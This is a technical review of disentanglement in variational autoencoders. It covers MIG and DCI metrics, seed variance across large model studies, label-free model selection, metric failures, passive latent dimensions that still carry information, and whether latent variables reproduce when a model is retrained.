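Suppose a data set shows a heart at four horizontal positions and four angles (45°, 135°, 225° and 315°), with all 16 combinations equally common. Each factor then has an entropy of 2 bits. The table compares three noise-free codes.

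| Code | MIG | DCI |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension for position and one for angle | 1 | 1 |
| One dimension for position, one for the cosine of the angle and one for its sine | 0.5 | 1 |
| One dimension that numbers the combinations from 1 to 16 | 1 | 0 |

In the second code, the cosine and the sine each take two values, so each carries 1 bit about the angle. The gap for the angle is therefore zero, which halves MIG. DCI is unaffected because no dimension helps to predict more than one factor. In the third code, a single dimension carries all the information about both factors and no other dimension carries any, so MIG is perfect. Yet a traversal of this dimension would show the heart turning through its four angles, jumping to the next position and turning again.

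Trained models sometimes combine factors in a similar way. In *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders*, Shi (2026) found one latent variable that encoded both shape and size on dSprites. Its distribution had separate peaks for different combinations of the two.

MIG and DCI can also rank methods differently. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* compared a β-VAE with DIP-VAE-II, a variant that penalizes correlations between latent dimensions, on the 3DShapes images. DIP-VAE-II had the higher DCI score (0.867 against 0.805), but the β-VAE had the higher MIG (0.169 against 0.089). Across thousands of models, however, Locatello and colleagues found that MIG and DCI usually ranked models in a similar order, although the agreement between measures was weaker on some data sets than on others.

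Both scores also depend on which factors the evaluator chose. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (Duan, Matthey and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of colour. If the chosen factors include hue and saturation, a model that separates red, green and blue perfectly will lose points.

### The 12,000-model study

In 2019, Locatello and colleagues used these two scores and four others to compare the β-VAE with five related methods, including FactorVAE and the model of Chen and colleagues. Each method has a setting for the strength of its penalty, such as β, and they tried six values of that setting. They trained every combination with 50 random seeds on seven data sets, for a total of 12,600 models. A seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator, so it affects, for example, a network's initial weights. All the models had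 ten latent dimensions, the same network design and the same number of training steps.

Averaged over data sets and measures, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% was due to the seed. The shares differed a lot between data sets, as these figures for the DCI score show:

| Data set | Method | Added by strength | Seed |
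|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 41% | 36% | 23% |
| dSprites in random colours | 39% | 41% | 20% |
| dSprites on a noisy background | 21% | 21% | 58% |
| dSprites on patches of *The Scream* | 50% | 24% | 26% |
| Cars3D (images of car models) | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| 3DShapes | 21% | 57% | 22% |
| SmallNORB (photographs of toys) | 71% | 18% | 11% |

Locatello and colleagues found that the ranges of scores for different methods overlapped heavily, and that in many cases a lucky run with a bad setting beat an unlucky run with a good one. Comparing one run of a new method with one run of an old one therefore provides little evidence about which method is better.

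These percentages depend on the penalty strengths tested and the score used. If the study had included more extreme penalty strengths, strength would probably have explained more of the variance. On dSprites, the seed accounted for 23% of the variance in DCI but 46% of the variance in the score that the FactorVAE paper introduced. A large percentage also doesn't necessarily mean that scores varied a lot. On Cars3D, the seed accounted for 96% of the variance in one measure, but that would be unimportant if nearly all the models had similar scores.

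### Seed dependence in later work

Later experiments have found the same sensitivity, though not in every case. The causal intervention study trained each of six types of autoencoder with three seeds per data set. On dSprites, the DCI score of a β-VAE with β = 4 ranged from 0.157 to 0.471, with an average of 0.305. With only three values so far apart, the average is very uncertain, and its standard 95% confidence interval runs from below 0 to about 0.7.

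FactorVAE was much steadier on 3DShapes, with an average DCI of 0.749 and a standard deviation of 0.031. But its MIG on the same data averaged only 0.071, with a standard deviation of 0.046, so whether the method counts as stable depends on which score is used. The β-VAE was even steadier on 3DShapes, with a standard deviation of 0.011 in DCI, so its instability on dSprites came from the combination of method and data.

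Seed variation can also create patterns that look meaningful. In the same study, DCI on dSprites with one seed was 0.471 at β = 4, 0.384 at β = 8 and 0.573 at β = 16. The drop of 0.087 is small compared with the range of 0.314 between seeds at β = 4, so chance is enough to explain it. The paper attributes the drop to a conflict between switching off latent dimensions and keeping them, which could also be right.

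Shi trained each model with ten seeds but, for each of two model families, reported only the seed with the lowest reconstruction error. Shi's method adds a reward for latent variables with widely spread values. A β-VAE reached a FactorVAE score of 0.891 with this reward and 0.847 without it. Readers cannot tell whether this gap of 0.044 is larger than the differences between seeds, because the other nine results are missing. Shi acknowledges that the tables show best-case performance and do not support claims about expected performance or statistical significance.

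Choosing the best run can inflate scores substantially. If scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.13, roughly like those of the β-VAE above, the best of ten runs will average about 0.50. Shi did not choose seeds by their disentanglement scores, so those scores may not be inflated this much, or at all. The reported 38% reduction in reconstruction error is more doubtful, because reconstruction error also determined the choice of seed. Chance still affects the comparison even though the models in each family shared a seed, because different objectives can lead training in different directions from the same starting weights.

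### Choosing a good model without labels

Users who have labels for the true factors can work around seed dependence by training, say, 50 models and choosing the best one. Locatello and colleagues could not find a reliable way to make that choice without labels. Reconstruction error, the KL term, the training objective and total correlation had no consistent relationship with the disentanglement scores. No method was consistently best, and no rule for setting the penalty strength worked across data sets.

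They also tested whether users could find good settings on a labelled data set and transfer them to an unlabelled one. In each trial, they used one seed to find the settings with the best score, trained a model with those settings and another seed, and compared it with a randomly chosen model. On the same data set and by the same score, the model with the chosen settings scored at least as well 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9%, barely better than chance, when the score was different as well. Even if the transfer succeeded, a user would still not know which seeds had produced good models.

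Duan and colleagues proposed using agreement between runs instead. Their method, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), assumes that disentangled codes for a given data set are alike, while entangled codes differ from one another. This assumption relies on Rolínek and colleagues' analysis, in which the training objective favours the same principal directions in every run.

UDR compares models that have the same settings but different seeds. For each pair, it measures how strongly every latent dimension of one model is related to every dimension of the other, ignoring order and sign. The pair's score is high if each informative dimension is strongly related to exactly one dimension of the other model. A model's final score is the median of its pairwise scores.

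If two models have the same two latent variables in a different order, UDR gives the pair a score of 1. If one code is a 45° rotation of the other, and the variables are independent with equal variance, each variable in one code has a correlation of magnitude 0.71 with each variable in the other. The correlation version of UDR then gives about 0.35.

Duan and colleagues tested the idea on 5,400 models from six methods. On dSprites and 3DShapes, UDR ranked settings much as the label-based scores did and picked good models about as well. Its rankings also correlated with performance on two later tasks, in fair classification and reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that agreement between runs is informative on standard data sets, and it partly answers the pessimistic conclusion of the 12,000-model study.

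However, agreement between runs is evidence of statistical identifiability, not structural identifiability. If every run encoded the sum and the difference of two positions, UDR would give all of them a perfect score. Duan and colleagues accept this to some extent, since they count a model as disentangled if it recovers any plausible set of independent factors. That definition is reasonable for some purposes, but a model can meet it even if its variables don't match the concepts a user has in mind.

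Because UDR uses the median, a good run will score low if only 10 of 50 runs find a good code, since most of its comparisons will be with bad runs. UDR therefore works best when good runs are common, and it can miss a rare success. It also divides by the number of informative dimensions, so that a model is not penalized for finding fewer factors than another. Two models that had both found only horizontal position could get a perfect score, and a user would have to check the reconstructions to notice what was missing.

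Three years later, *Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors* (2022) still described choosing models without labels as an open problem. It proposed another label-free ranking, which also correlated well with performance on later tasks.

### Changing the data while keeping the method

If a VAE finds the true factors because they happen to line up with the directions its objective favors, disturbing this alignment should make it fail. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) tested this in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for (Beta-)VAE Based Architectures*. They slightly altered every image in standard data sets, preserving the generative factors but changing how the pixels varied. The leading VAE-based methods no longer produced disentangled codes, while a method not based on VAEs did as well as before.

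The factors were just as independent after the alteration, and the methods had the same penalties, so neither independence nor the penalties can be enough to explain the earlier success. The result for the other method makes it unlikely that the altered images were simply harder to learn from. But Zietlow and colleagues designed the alterations to cause this failure, so the experiment doesn't show how often the factors behind ordinary photographs line up with the preferred directions.

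*Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement* took a related approach, with a new data set of squares that move on a grid without overlapping their previous positions. If a square is 8 pixels wide and moves in steps of 8 pixels, one step turns 64 pixels black and 64 white, and so does a jump across the whole image. A loss that compares images pixel by pixel therefore gives the same distance between any two positions. It provides no information that the positions form a line, which a person watching the square would easily see.

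VAE-based methods failed to disentangle these images. They succeeded again with a different reconstruction loss, one that responded to how far the squares had moved. The data and the factors were the same both times, so the failure came from how the original loss measured distance. Success on dSprites depends partly on the overlap between its images. When a shape moves by one pixel, most of it overlaps its old position, and the overlap shrinks gradually as it moves further.

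Other experiments change how often factors occur together. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (2021), Träuble, Creager and colleagues trained 4,260 models on data sets with deliberately correlated pairs of factors. The models learned these correlations, and their latent variables tended to mix the correlated factors.

A rough calculation for two Gaussian factors shows why this can happen. If size and horizontal position have a correlation of 0.8, a code with one variable for each has a total correlation of about 0.51 nats when the encoder noise is small. A code that uses the sum and difference of the standardised factors has a total correlation of zero, because the sum and difference are uncorrelated. With β = 4, the objective penalises the more natural code, which keeps size and position separate, by about 2 nats more per image. This penalty favours the blends,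 though other parts of the objective can outweigh it.

Photographs of faces have correlations of this kind, for example between being male and having a beard. On CelebA, the causal intervention study found that an ordinary VAE had an average DCI score of 0.099, while four variants with other objectives scored between 0.073 and 0.087. It attributes this result to the correlated attributes. This is weaker evidence than the experiment by Träuble and colleagues, because CelebA differs from synthetic data in many other ways. All the scores were also close to zero, and the β-VAE scored slightly higher than the ordinary VAE on MIG.

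In the most extreme form of correlation, the training data leave out some combinations of factors altogether. The training images might show squares only on the left but hearts and ellipses everywhere. A model with separate variables for shape and position should still be able to encode a square on the right. In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) investigated why models with highly disentangled codes often fail such tests. When models failed, the encoder contributed to the error as well as the decoder, because it put the unseen combinations in the wrong part of the latent space.

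A latent variable can track position accurately on every combination of factors in the training data and still give the wrong position for a new combination. A name chosen by looking at familiar images therefore describes how the variable behaved on those images, and it may not hold for others.

### When the scores are wrong

Correlated factors also make disentanglement harder to measure. Suppose two factors each have two equally common values, and a perfect code has one dimension for each factor. If the factors are independent, MIG is 1. If their values match in 90% of images, each dimension also carries 0.53 bits of information about the other factor, and MIG falls to 0.47 even though the code is still perfect.

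Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, studied such errors systematically. They built codes directly from known factors instead of training models, so any wrong score had to come from the measure. Besides DCI, they focused on two measures common in identifiability research. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each factor with a different latent dimension, choosing the pairing with the highest average correlation. R² measures how well a regression can predict the factors from the whole code. Of the 62 papers they surveyed, 25 used MCC, 9 used R² and 2 used DCI.

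A mixed code can get a high MCC when the factors are correlated. Suppose the factors x and y have equal variance and the latent variables are 3x + 2y and 2x + 3y. If x and y are independent, MCC is 0.83. If their correlation is 0.9, MCC rises to 0.98, although the latent variables are the same blends as before. In the experiments of Joshi and colleagues, MCC reached 0.97 for mixed codes. DCI was too low instead, with scores near zero even for codes that preserved all the information about the factors.

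Missing factors can also make the scores misleading. When a code contained only one of ten independent factors, MCC was still 1, because it scored only the pairs it could match. R² and DCI correctly fell in that case, and correctly stayed near 1 when the only missing factor was the cube of another factor in the code. But they also fell when the missing factor depended on two others together, even though the code had lost no information. In an electrical circuit, for example, voltage equals current times resistance, so a code with current and resistance is enough to work out the voltage. R² and DCI can still be lower because the code has no variable for voltage. Someone studying the circuit might well want that variable, but whether its absence is a fault depends on their purpose, not on how much the model has learned.

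The number of latent dimensions also affects the scores. Joshi and colleagues found that DCI for a linearly mixed code rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 dimensions per factor to about 0.80 with ten. The usual VAE for dSprites has ten dimensions for five factors, or two per factor, and at that ratio the measures still distinguished mixed from disentangled codes. A VAE with 50 dimensions for the same five factors would have ten per factor, so a high DCI score would be weaker evidence that its code was disentangled.

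A random code can get a high MCC when there are many latent dimensions and few labelled examples, because some dimension will correlate with each factor by chance. Pure noise scored 0.83 when there were half as many dimensions as examples and as many dimensions as factors. Joshi and colleagues consider MCC unreliable once there is more than about one dimension for every ten examples. Locatello and colleagues were far below this limit, with ten dimensions and thousands of images, but a study with 50 dimensions and 200 labelled examples would exceed it. Joshi and colleagues recommend scoring a random code of the same size as a baseline.

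R² was the most robust of the three measures to correlated factors and to noise. However, it cannot distinguish separate variables from rotated ones, because a regression can undo the rotation. A high R² is therefore evidence that a code contains information about size, but not that one latent variable represents size.

The critique covers only constructed codes without encoder noise, so it does not establish how many published scores for VAEs are wrong. Joshi and colleagues also found all three measures reliable when the factors were independent and the code had one dimension per factor. The factors are independent in most synthetic benchmarks but usually not in photographs.

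### How far results from synthetic data reach

Synthetic data are good for finding causes because researchers can make controlled changes that are impossible with a collection of photographs. Zietlow and colleagues changed only the pixels, and Träuble and colleagues changed the correlation between two factors.

These experiments are much less useful for predicting how often a method will succeed on other data. Locatello and colleagues point out that their data sets have a small number of independent factors, with every value equally common and no hidden common causes. They tested only one network design and one number of latent dimensions. Good settings transferred well from dSprites to its coloured version, but not reliably to the other data sets. In the causal intervention study, a β-VAE had a higher DCI score than an ordinary VAE on dSprites (0.305 against 0.100), but a lower one on SmallNORB's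 photographs of toys (0.223 against 0.268). If results change this much between standard benchmarks, a high score on one is weak evidence that a method will work on faces or medical scans.

A score on synthetic data also compares the code with the variables of the program that generated the images, which can differ from what people see. The rotation label in dSprites has 40 values, or about 5.3 bits, but a square looks the same after each quarter turn. On images of squares alone, no code could carry more than about 3.3 of those bits, so the gap that MIG measures for rotation could not exceed about 0.62 out of 1, even if the code distinguished every visibly different angle.

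## Measurements of mean codes against sampled codes

People usually read an image's mean code, and most disentanglement scores also use it. But methods such as FactorVAE penalise the total correlation of sampled codes. The two kinds of code are not interchangeable. In models from their 12,000-model study, Locatello and colleagues found that the dimensions of the mean code were often dependent even when those of the sampled code were independent.

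They encoded 10,000 images with each model, either taking the means or drawing samples. They then fitted a Gaussian to the codes and calculated its total correlation:

½ (Σ ln Cᵢᵢ − ln det C)

where C is the covariance matrix of the codes. For two variables with correlation ρ, this is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), so a correlation of 0.9 gives 0.83 nats. On dSprites in random colours, stronger regularisation generally lowered the total correlation of the sampled codes but raised that of the mean codes. The other data sets showed largely the same pattern, and so did the average mutual information between pairs of dimensions. Regularising a model more strongly therefore seemed to make the code that people read more entangled.

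One method, DIP-VAE-I, kept the total correlation of the means low at every regularisation strength. Its objective penalises the squared covariances of the mean codes, whereas DIP-VAE-II penalises the covariances of the sampled codes. The fitted Gaussian's total correlation depends only on covariances, so DIP-VAE-I does well on this measure almost by construction.

A low score of this kind does not prove independence. In *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2020) plotted pairs of DIP-VAE-I's latent variables on 3DShapes and found some that were almost uncorrelated but clearly dependent. The horizontal and vertical coordinates of points spread evenly around a circle are also uncorrelated but dependent.

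### A faint copy hidden by noise

A small example shows how means can be correlated when samples are not. Suppose dimension 1 is active, with a σ of 0.1 and means whose variance is 1. Dimension 2 is passive, with a σ of 1, and its mean is always 0.01 times the mean of dimension 1. An image with a mean of 1.2 on dimension 1 then has a mean of 0.012 on dimension 2.

| | Mean codes | Sampled codes |
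|---|---|---|
| Variance of dimension 1 | 1 | 1.01 |
| Variance of dimension 2 | 0.0001 | 1.0001 |
| Covariance | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.00995 |
| Total correlation | infinite | 0.00005 nats |

Correlation does not depend on scale, so a copy at a hundredth of the original size correlates with the original as strongly as a full-size copy does. Sampling leaves the covariance unchanged but adds noise with 10,000 times the copy's variance to dimension 2.

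Cheng and colleagues give a similar example, with a copy a tenth of the original size. They also prove more generally that if the means are Gaussian and every σ lies between two fixed positive values, the total correlation of the samples has an upper limit that does not depend on the total correlation of the means. The means can therefore become arbitrarily dependent while the samples stay below the limit, and a penalty on the samples does not necessarily prevent this.

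Bonheme and Grzes (2021), in *Be More Active!*, traced the discrepancy in trained models to the passive dimensions. The theorem doesn't identify which dimensions cause it. They used 9,000 of the models released by Locatello and colleagues, covering five methods and six data sets. They sorted the models' dimensions into types and recalculated the scores without the passive ones. For the model of Chen and colleagues on dSprites with a noisy background, the total correlation of the full mean codes reached about 2 nats. Without the passive dimensions, the means and the samples had similar scores, all below 0.04 nats.

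This explains the trend with regularisation, because a stronger penalty makes more dimensions passive, and each one can add a faint copy or blend of other dimensions to the mean code. The active dimensions, which hold most of the information, were about as independent in the means as in the samples. DIP-VAE-I also fits the explanation. Its objective pulls the variance of every mean towards 1, which discourages passive dimensions because their means hardly vary.

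Correlations between pairs of dimensions can understate how much the dimensions of the mean code depend on each other. If a passive mean has a correlation of 0.5 with each of four independent active means, those four completely determine it. The total correlation is then infinite, even though no pair has a correlation above 0.5.

Training does little to remove these traces. A mean of 0.01 adds only ½ × 0.01², or 0.00005 nats, to the KL term, and the correlation barely affects a penalty on sampled codes. Bonheme and Grzes saved 300 snapshots of a β-VAE with β = 8 as it trained on dSprites. The correlations of its passive dimensions changed a lot during training and were often above 0.2, while those of its active dimensions mostly stayed low. Bonheme and Grzes think the correlations are probably a by-product of how neural networks train, though they say a full explanation would need closer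 study of the training process.

The number of passive dimensions only partly explains the total correlation of the means. Annealed VAEs let more information through as training proceeds, up to a final limit. The number of passive dimensions stayed nearly constant across final limits on most data sets, but the total correlation of the means still changed with the limit, so the strength of the passive dimensions' correlations must have changed. Removing the passive dimensions still lowered the total correlation.

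An experiment by Cheng and colleagues indirectly supports this. They penalised the encoder's variance, keeping its sum over all dimensions between about 0.01 and 0.04. A passive dimension in the usual sense has a variance near 1, so none could be passive. The gap between the two total correlations almost disappeared on dSprites. But independent means did not produce one variable per factor. On 3DShapes, two nearly independent variables each represented part of the range of object colours.

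### Active, passive and mixed dimensions

Researchers call the split into active and passive dimensions the polarised regime. Rolínek and colleagues defined it for one image at a time. Bonheme and Grzes extended the definition to a whole data set, adding a third category, mixed dimensions.

| Type | Encoder variance σ² across images | Mean μ across images |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Always close to 0 | Varies more than in passive dimensions |
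| Passive | Always close to 1 | Always close to 0 |
| Mixed | Close to 0 for some images and 1 for others | Often close to 0, but spread out for the images that use the dimension |

In practice, the classification of dimensions uses only σ². A dimension is passive if the average of σ² is within 0.1 of 1 and its variance across images is at most 0.1. It is active if the average and the variance are both at most 0.1. Every other dimension is mixed.

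A mixed dimension is informative for only some images. Suppose one dimension follows the rotation of hearts, with a σ² of 0.01, and is pure noise for squares and ellipses, with a σ² of 1. An upright heart and a square might both have a mean of 0 on this dimension, but the 0 represents an angle only for the heart. A table of mean codes would not show this difference, because only σ² distinguishes the two codes. A person who named the dimension "rotation" after looking at hearts would misread the code of every square.

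If the three shapes are equally common, σ² has an average of 0.67 and a variance of 0.22, so the rule correctly classifies the dimension as mixed. But if only a tenth of the images show hearts, the average is 0.901 and the variance is 0.088, and the rule classifies it as passive. If the hearts' means have a variance of 1, the variance of the means over all images is still about 0.1, ten times the usual threshold for an active dimension. The two rules would then give different labels, and neither would show that the dimension works well for hearts. Plotting σ² for individual images avoids this problem.

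The conditions also depend on the prior. In an identifiable VAE (iVAE), passive dimensions match the learned prior for each image's group instead of a standard Gaussian. *The Polarised Regime of Variational Autoencoders* (Bonheme, 2023) shows a passive dimension of an iVAE trained on dSprites whose encoder variance was only about 0.06 to 0.12, close to its prior's variance. The rule for ordinary VAEs could misclassify this dimension as active. A small σ indicates that a dimension is active only if it is small compared with the prior's standard deviation.

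### Posterior collapse and its criteria

If every dimension becomes passive, the sampled code carries no information about the image. Researchers call this posterior collapse, and the polarised regime selective posterior collapse. A very large β can cause full collapse. Selective collapse also occurs when a model has more dimensions than it needs. Clapham and colleagues found that β-VAEs with ten latent dimensions used all ten on MNIST, whereas one with 128 used only about 11.

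There are several tests for whether a dimension has collapsed. In one, a dimension is collapsed if its KL divergence from the prior stays below a small threshold for a large enough fraction of the images. A more common test is the active-units rule, under which a dimension is active if the variance of its mean across images is above 0.01. Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov introduced this rule in 2016 because the variances in their models formed two widely separated groups. Removing the inactive dimensions changed the log-likelihood of test images by less than 0.06 nats.

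Clapham and colleagues proposed a third test, based on the entropy of the mean, and showed how the tests are related. One can predict a dimension's mean for a new image by choosing a probability distribution, and score the prediction by the negative logarithm of the density that distribution assigns to the true value.

- If you have to use the standard Gaussian, your average cost is ½ ln 2π + ½ E[μ²]. Apart from a constant, this is the part of the KL term that depends on the mean.
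- If you can use any Gaussian, the lowest possible cost is ½ ln(2πe · Var μ), which depends only on the variance in the active-units rule.
- If you can use any distribution, the lowest possible cost is the entropy of μ.

A Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same variance, so a dimension whose mean has a small variance must also have a low entropy. But a dimension can have a low entropy without a small variance. If the means were split about evenly between values very close to −1 and values very close to 1, their variance would be about 1 but their entropy would be very low, and the entropy test could wrongly report a collapse.

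The entropy test and the active-units rule nearly always agreed. Of the 180 models, 96 had a clear split between collapsed and other dimensions, and in those the gap was so wide that almost any threshold inside it would have given the same answer.

All three tests measure how much a dimension varies or how far it departs from the prior, but not what the variation represents. In the faint-copy example, dimension 2 fails the active-units test by a factor of 100, but its mean exactly determines the mean of dimension 1.

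### What passive dimensions still contain

Clapham and colleagues tested for leftover content in their 180 models, which included β-VAEs, iVAEs and two types of autoencoder without encoder noise. Each type was trained on MNIST, SmallNORB and dSprites, with five regularisation strengths and three seeds.

They first reproduced the correlations. In the mean codes of β-VAEs and iVAEs, active dimensions had an average absolute correlation of only 0.03 to 0.04 with one another. Passive dimensions averaged 0.17 to 0.23, both with the active dimensions and with one another. This suggests that the passive dimensions share a common source, though the correlations alone do not identify it.

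They then trained a linear classifier to predict each image's label from its mean code. The label was the toy type on SmallNORB, the digit on MNIST and the shape on dSprites. Before training, they rescaled every dimension to the same variance so that passive dimensions would not be disadvantaged by their small size. As a control, they replaced the passive dimensions with as many columns of random noise.

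| Model and data set | Active only | Active and passive | Active and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| iVAE, SmallNORB | 63.8% | 96.7% | 61.2% |
| iVAE, dSprites | 43.1% | 80.1% | 42.0% |
| iVAE, MNIST | 97.4% | 98.5% | 96.7% |
| β-VAE, SmallNORB | 54.1% | 60.5% | 53.4% |
| β-VAE, dSprites | 44.1% | 50.4% | 44.3% |

The noise slightly reduced accuracy in most cases, so the gains did not come just from giving the classifier more columns. The passive dimensions of β-VAEs added much less than those of iVAEs, but these β-VAEs had only 10 latent dimensions, while the iVAEs had 30.

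Even without rescaling, the iVAE's passive dimensions raised accuracy on SmallNORB from 62.6% to 75.2%, so rescaling did not create the information. Accuracy was still lower than with rescaled codes because the classifier penalises large weights. A dimension that is 100 times smaller needs a weight 100 times larger to have the same effect, which makes the penalty 10,000 times larger. When Clapham and colleagues weakened the penalty, the difference in accuracy between original and rescaled codes shrank from 20.7 percentage points to 0.4.

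Finding the label in an iVAE's code may only show that the network copied it, because the encoder receives the label as an input along with the image. Clapham and colleagues therefore tried to predict factors that were independent of the label. On dSprites, adding the passive dimensions raised the accuracy for size from 41.0% to 51.2% and for position from 17.1% to 23.0%. On SmallNORB, it raised the accuracy for the camera's direction from 14.7% to 18.5% and for its height from 16.1% to 19.4%. Adding noise columns did not improve accuracy for any of the four factors. A copy of the label could not produce these gains, though they are much smaller than the gains for the label itself.

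Clapham and colleagues trained a β-VAE, which has no access to labels, on dSprites with 128 latent dimensions, of which 118 collapsed. Its passive dimensions improved predictions of size by 7 points, rotation by 8, and position by 18 to 22. On their own, even without rescaling, they also predicted shape with 53.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. An excess of latent dimensions can therefore be enough to leave information in the passive ones, even without labels.

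The content was spread more widely in the iVAE. When the classifier predicted shape from one passive dimension at a time, 94% of the dimensions in the iVAE beat chance, compared with 34% in the 128-dimension β-VAE. About half would beat chance by luck if they contained no information about shape. In the β-VAE, a classifier can therefore detect the information only by combining many passive dimensions.

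Clapham and colleagues also calculated how much of the classifier's accuracy to attribute to the passive dimensions as a group. For β-VAEs the share was 42% after rescaling, mostly because of how many dimensions were passive. These dimensions contributed less than their number would suggest, since a random group of the same size would have been credited with 3.74 more percentage points of accuracy.

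It is less clear whether the passive dimensions contain anything that the active ones lack. Clapham and colleagues used regression to remove from the iVAE's passive means whatever the active means could explain, and accuracy barely changed (96.35% before and 96.22% after on SmallNORB). However, such a regression normally removes only linear relationships. If an active mean a is spread symmetrically around zero and a passive mean equals 0.01a², the two are uncorrelated, so a linear regression removes nothing. A linear classifier separating extreme values of a from middling ones would still improve greatly with the passive dimension, even though that dimension contains no new information. Comparing the results with a nonlinear classifier that read only the active dimensions would help to settle this.

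The encoder's design is a plausible source of the traces. In the standard network for these experiments, every mean is a weighted sum of the same 256 values from the previous layer. These values contain a lot of information about the image, so even tiny leftover weights would give a passive mean a faint trace of that information. This would explain the shared correlations and the content in models without labels. Clapham and colleagues hypothesize that an iVAE's prior, which depends on the label, also adds a faint copy of the label to every dimension.

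The content disappears when the classifier reads sampled codes. These are the accuracies for passive dimensions alone:

| Model and data set | Mean codes | Sampled codes | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| iVAE, SmallNORB | 87.5% | 20.1% | 21.2% |
| iVAE, MNIST | 85.0% | 10.4% | 11.6% |
| iVAE, dSprites | 74.9% | 33.3% | 34.4% |
| β-VAE, SmallNORB | 37.3% | 19.7% | 21.2% |

Active dimensions lost much less. The iVAE's active dimensions fell from 62.3% to 56.1% on SmallNORB and from 96.9% to 95.6% on MNIST. In a passive dimension, the average means of different classes are only about 0.01 apart, and Clapham and colleagues put the noise variance at about 1. Someone with only sampled codes would have to average about 10,000 of them per image to reduce the noise to the size of that difference. Even if the noise variance were only 0.09, as in Bonheme's example, its standard deviation would be 30 times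 the difference.

All of these results come from images and convolutional networks, and Clapham and colleagues leave open whether the results apply to models of sequences such as text. The comparison between an iVAE and a β-VAE with many spare dimensions uses only one trained β-VAE, so the figures of 94% and 34% could change with another random seed.

### Choosing which code to analyse

The choice between mean and sampled codes makes little difference for many purposes. *Improving VAE-based Representation Learning* compared classifiers that took sampled codes, mean codes, or means together with standard deviations as input, using four kinds of VAE. The classifiers' results differed by at most 1.5%.

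The classifiers in *Improving VAE-based Representation Learning* (2022) were small neural networks that took the whole code as input, so most of the information they used probably came from the active dimensions.

The choice between mean and sampled codes matters more for measures that ignore scale. Clapham and colleagues suggest that researchers overlooked the content of passive dimensions because they evaluate disentanglement on sampled codes, but Locatello and colleagues calculated every disentanglement score in their 12,000-model study from mean codes. Their version of MIG sorts the values of each dimension into 20 bins, so a faint but otherwise perfect copy of an active dimension would carry as much information about a factor as the original and reduce the gap for that factor to zero. Chen and colleagues originally calculated MIG from sampled codes, where noise would hide the copy and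 leave the gap almost unchanged. Real passive dimensions are rarely perfect copies, so the effect should usually be smaller, but two analysts could still give the same model different scores if one used mean codes and the other used sampled codes.

Rescaling every column to a variance of 1, as many analysts do before they cluster data or fit a regression, can have a similar effect. The passive means in the models of Clapham and colleagues typically had a standard deviation of about 0.006, so rescaling would enlarge them about 160 times and give them the same weight as the active dimensions. Bonheme and Grzes suggest removing passive dimensions before using methods that are sensitive to correlated inputs.

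However, removing the passive dimensions is a mistake if the aim is to find out what a code reveals. Suppose a hospital wants to share the mean codes of its scans without disclosing the patients' sex. A traversal of each passive dimension would show no change in the decoded scan, and every test for collapse would class these dimensions as unused because they vary little and the decoder barely depends on them. Their values could still contain information about sex. To check, the hospital would have to rescale the means and train a classifier on all of them together. It could remove the passive dimensions from the shared file, but it would still have to test the active ones.

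## Retraining studies in the sciences and in language-model interpretability

Scientists who interpret a latent variable have usually examined only one trained network. The name they choose is useful to others only if the variable reappears when someone retrains the network. On synthetic benchmarks, changing the random seed can alter disentanglement scores considerably, but computing those scores requires the true generative factors, which are rarely known for scientific data. Researchers can still train the same model several times and compare the codes directly.

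### Matching the latent variables of two runs

The order and signs of latent variables are arbitrary, so before comparing two training runs, researchers have to match the variables of one network to those of the other. They encode the same items with both networks and correlate every latent variable of the first with every latent variable of the second, which gives 400 correlations if each network has 20 latent variables. They then find the one-to-one pairing with the largest sum of absolute correlations. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible pairings of 20 variables, but the standard Hungarian algorithm finds the best one quickly.

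Matching is necessary, but it inflates the correlation because it always picks the most favourable pairing. Suppose two runs learn the same two latent variables, uncorrelated and with equal variance, except that the second run's axes are rotated by a random angle θ. The matched correlation is then the larger of |cos θ| and |sin θ|, which can't fall below 0.71 and averages 0.90 over all angles. With 20 latent variables, the axes can turn in many more directions, and a rough calculation gives an average of a little over 0.4 for a random rotation. The baseline for a matched correlation is therefore its value under a random rotation, not zero.

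### Ten models of the universe's matter

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *One latent to fit them all*, used a VAE to study how gas, stars and black holes change the distribution of matter in the universe. They had 5,072 simulations from four families, each paired with a simulation that included only gravity. For each pair, they calculated how much clumpier or smoother matter was in the full simulation at 18 length scales and three points in time. The VAE compressed these 54 numbers into two latent variables.

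To test reproducibility, Lin and colleagues trained ten models with identical settings. For each pair of models, they tried every order and sign of the latent variables and kept the highest average correlation. Every pair reached at least 0.6, and the mean was 0.84. They conclude that the latent space is robust.

The runs clearly learned much of the same information, but a correlation of 0.84 is not evidence that they learned the same two axes, because a random rotation would give a higher value, 0.90. The correlations between unmatched variables would help to show whether the axes agree. If two runs differ only by a rotation, a matched correlation of 0.84 comes with an unmatched correlation of 0.54. If the axes agree and the codes differ in some other way, the unmatched correlations could be close to zero.

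There is some reason to expect stable axes here, because the two main directions differ greatly in variance. In a principal component analysis of the same data, the first component accounted for 70–80% of the variance and the second for 10–15%. Encoder noise could also have lowered the correlation. Lin and colleagues kept only models in which the variance of the mean codes was between 1 and 10 times the average encoder variance. At those ratios, the sampled codes of two identical networks would correlate at only 0.50 to 0.91, even though their mean codes would correlate perfectly.

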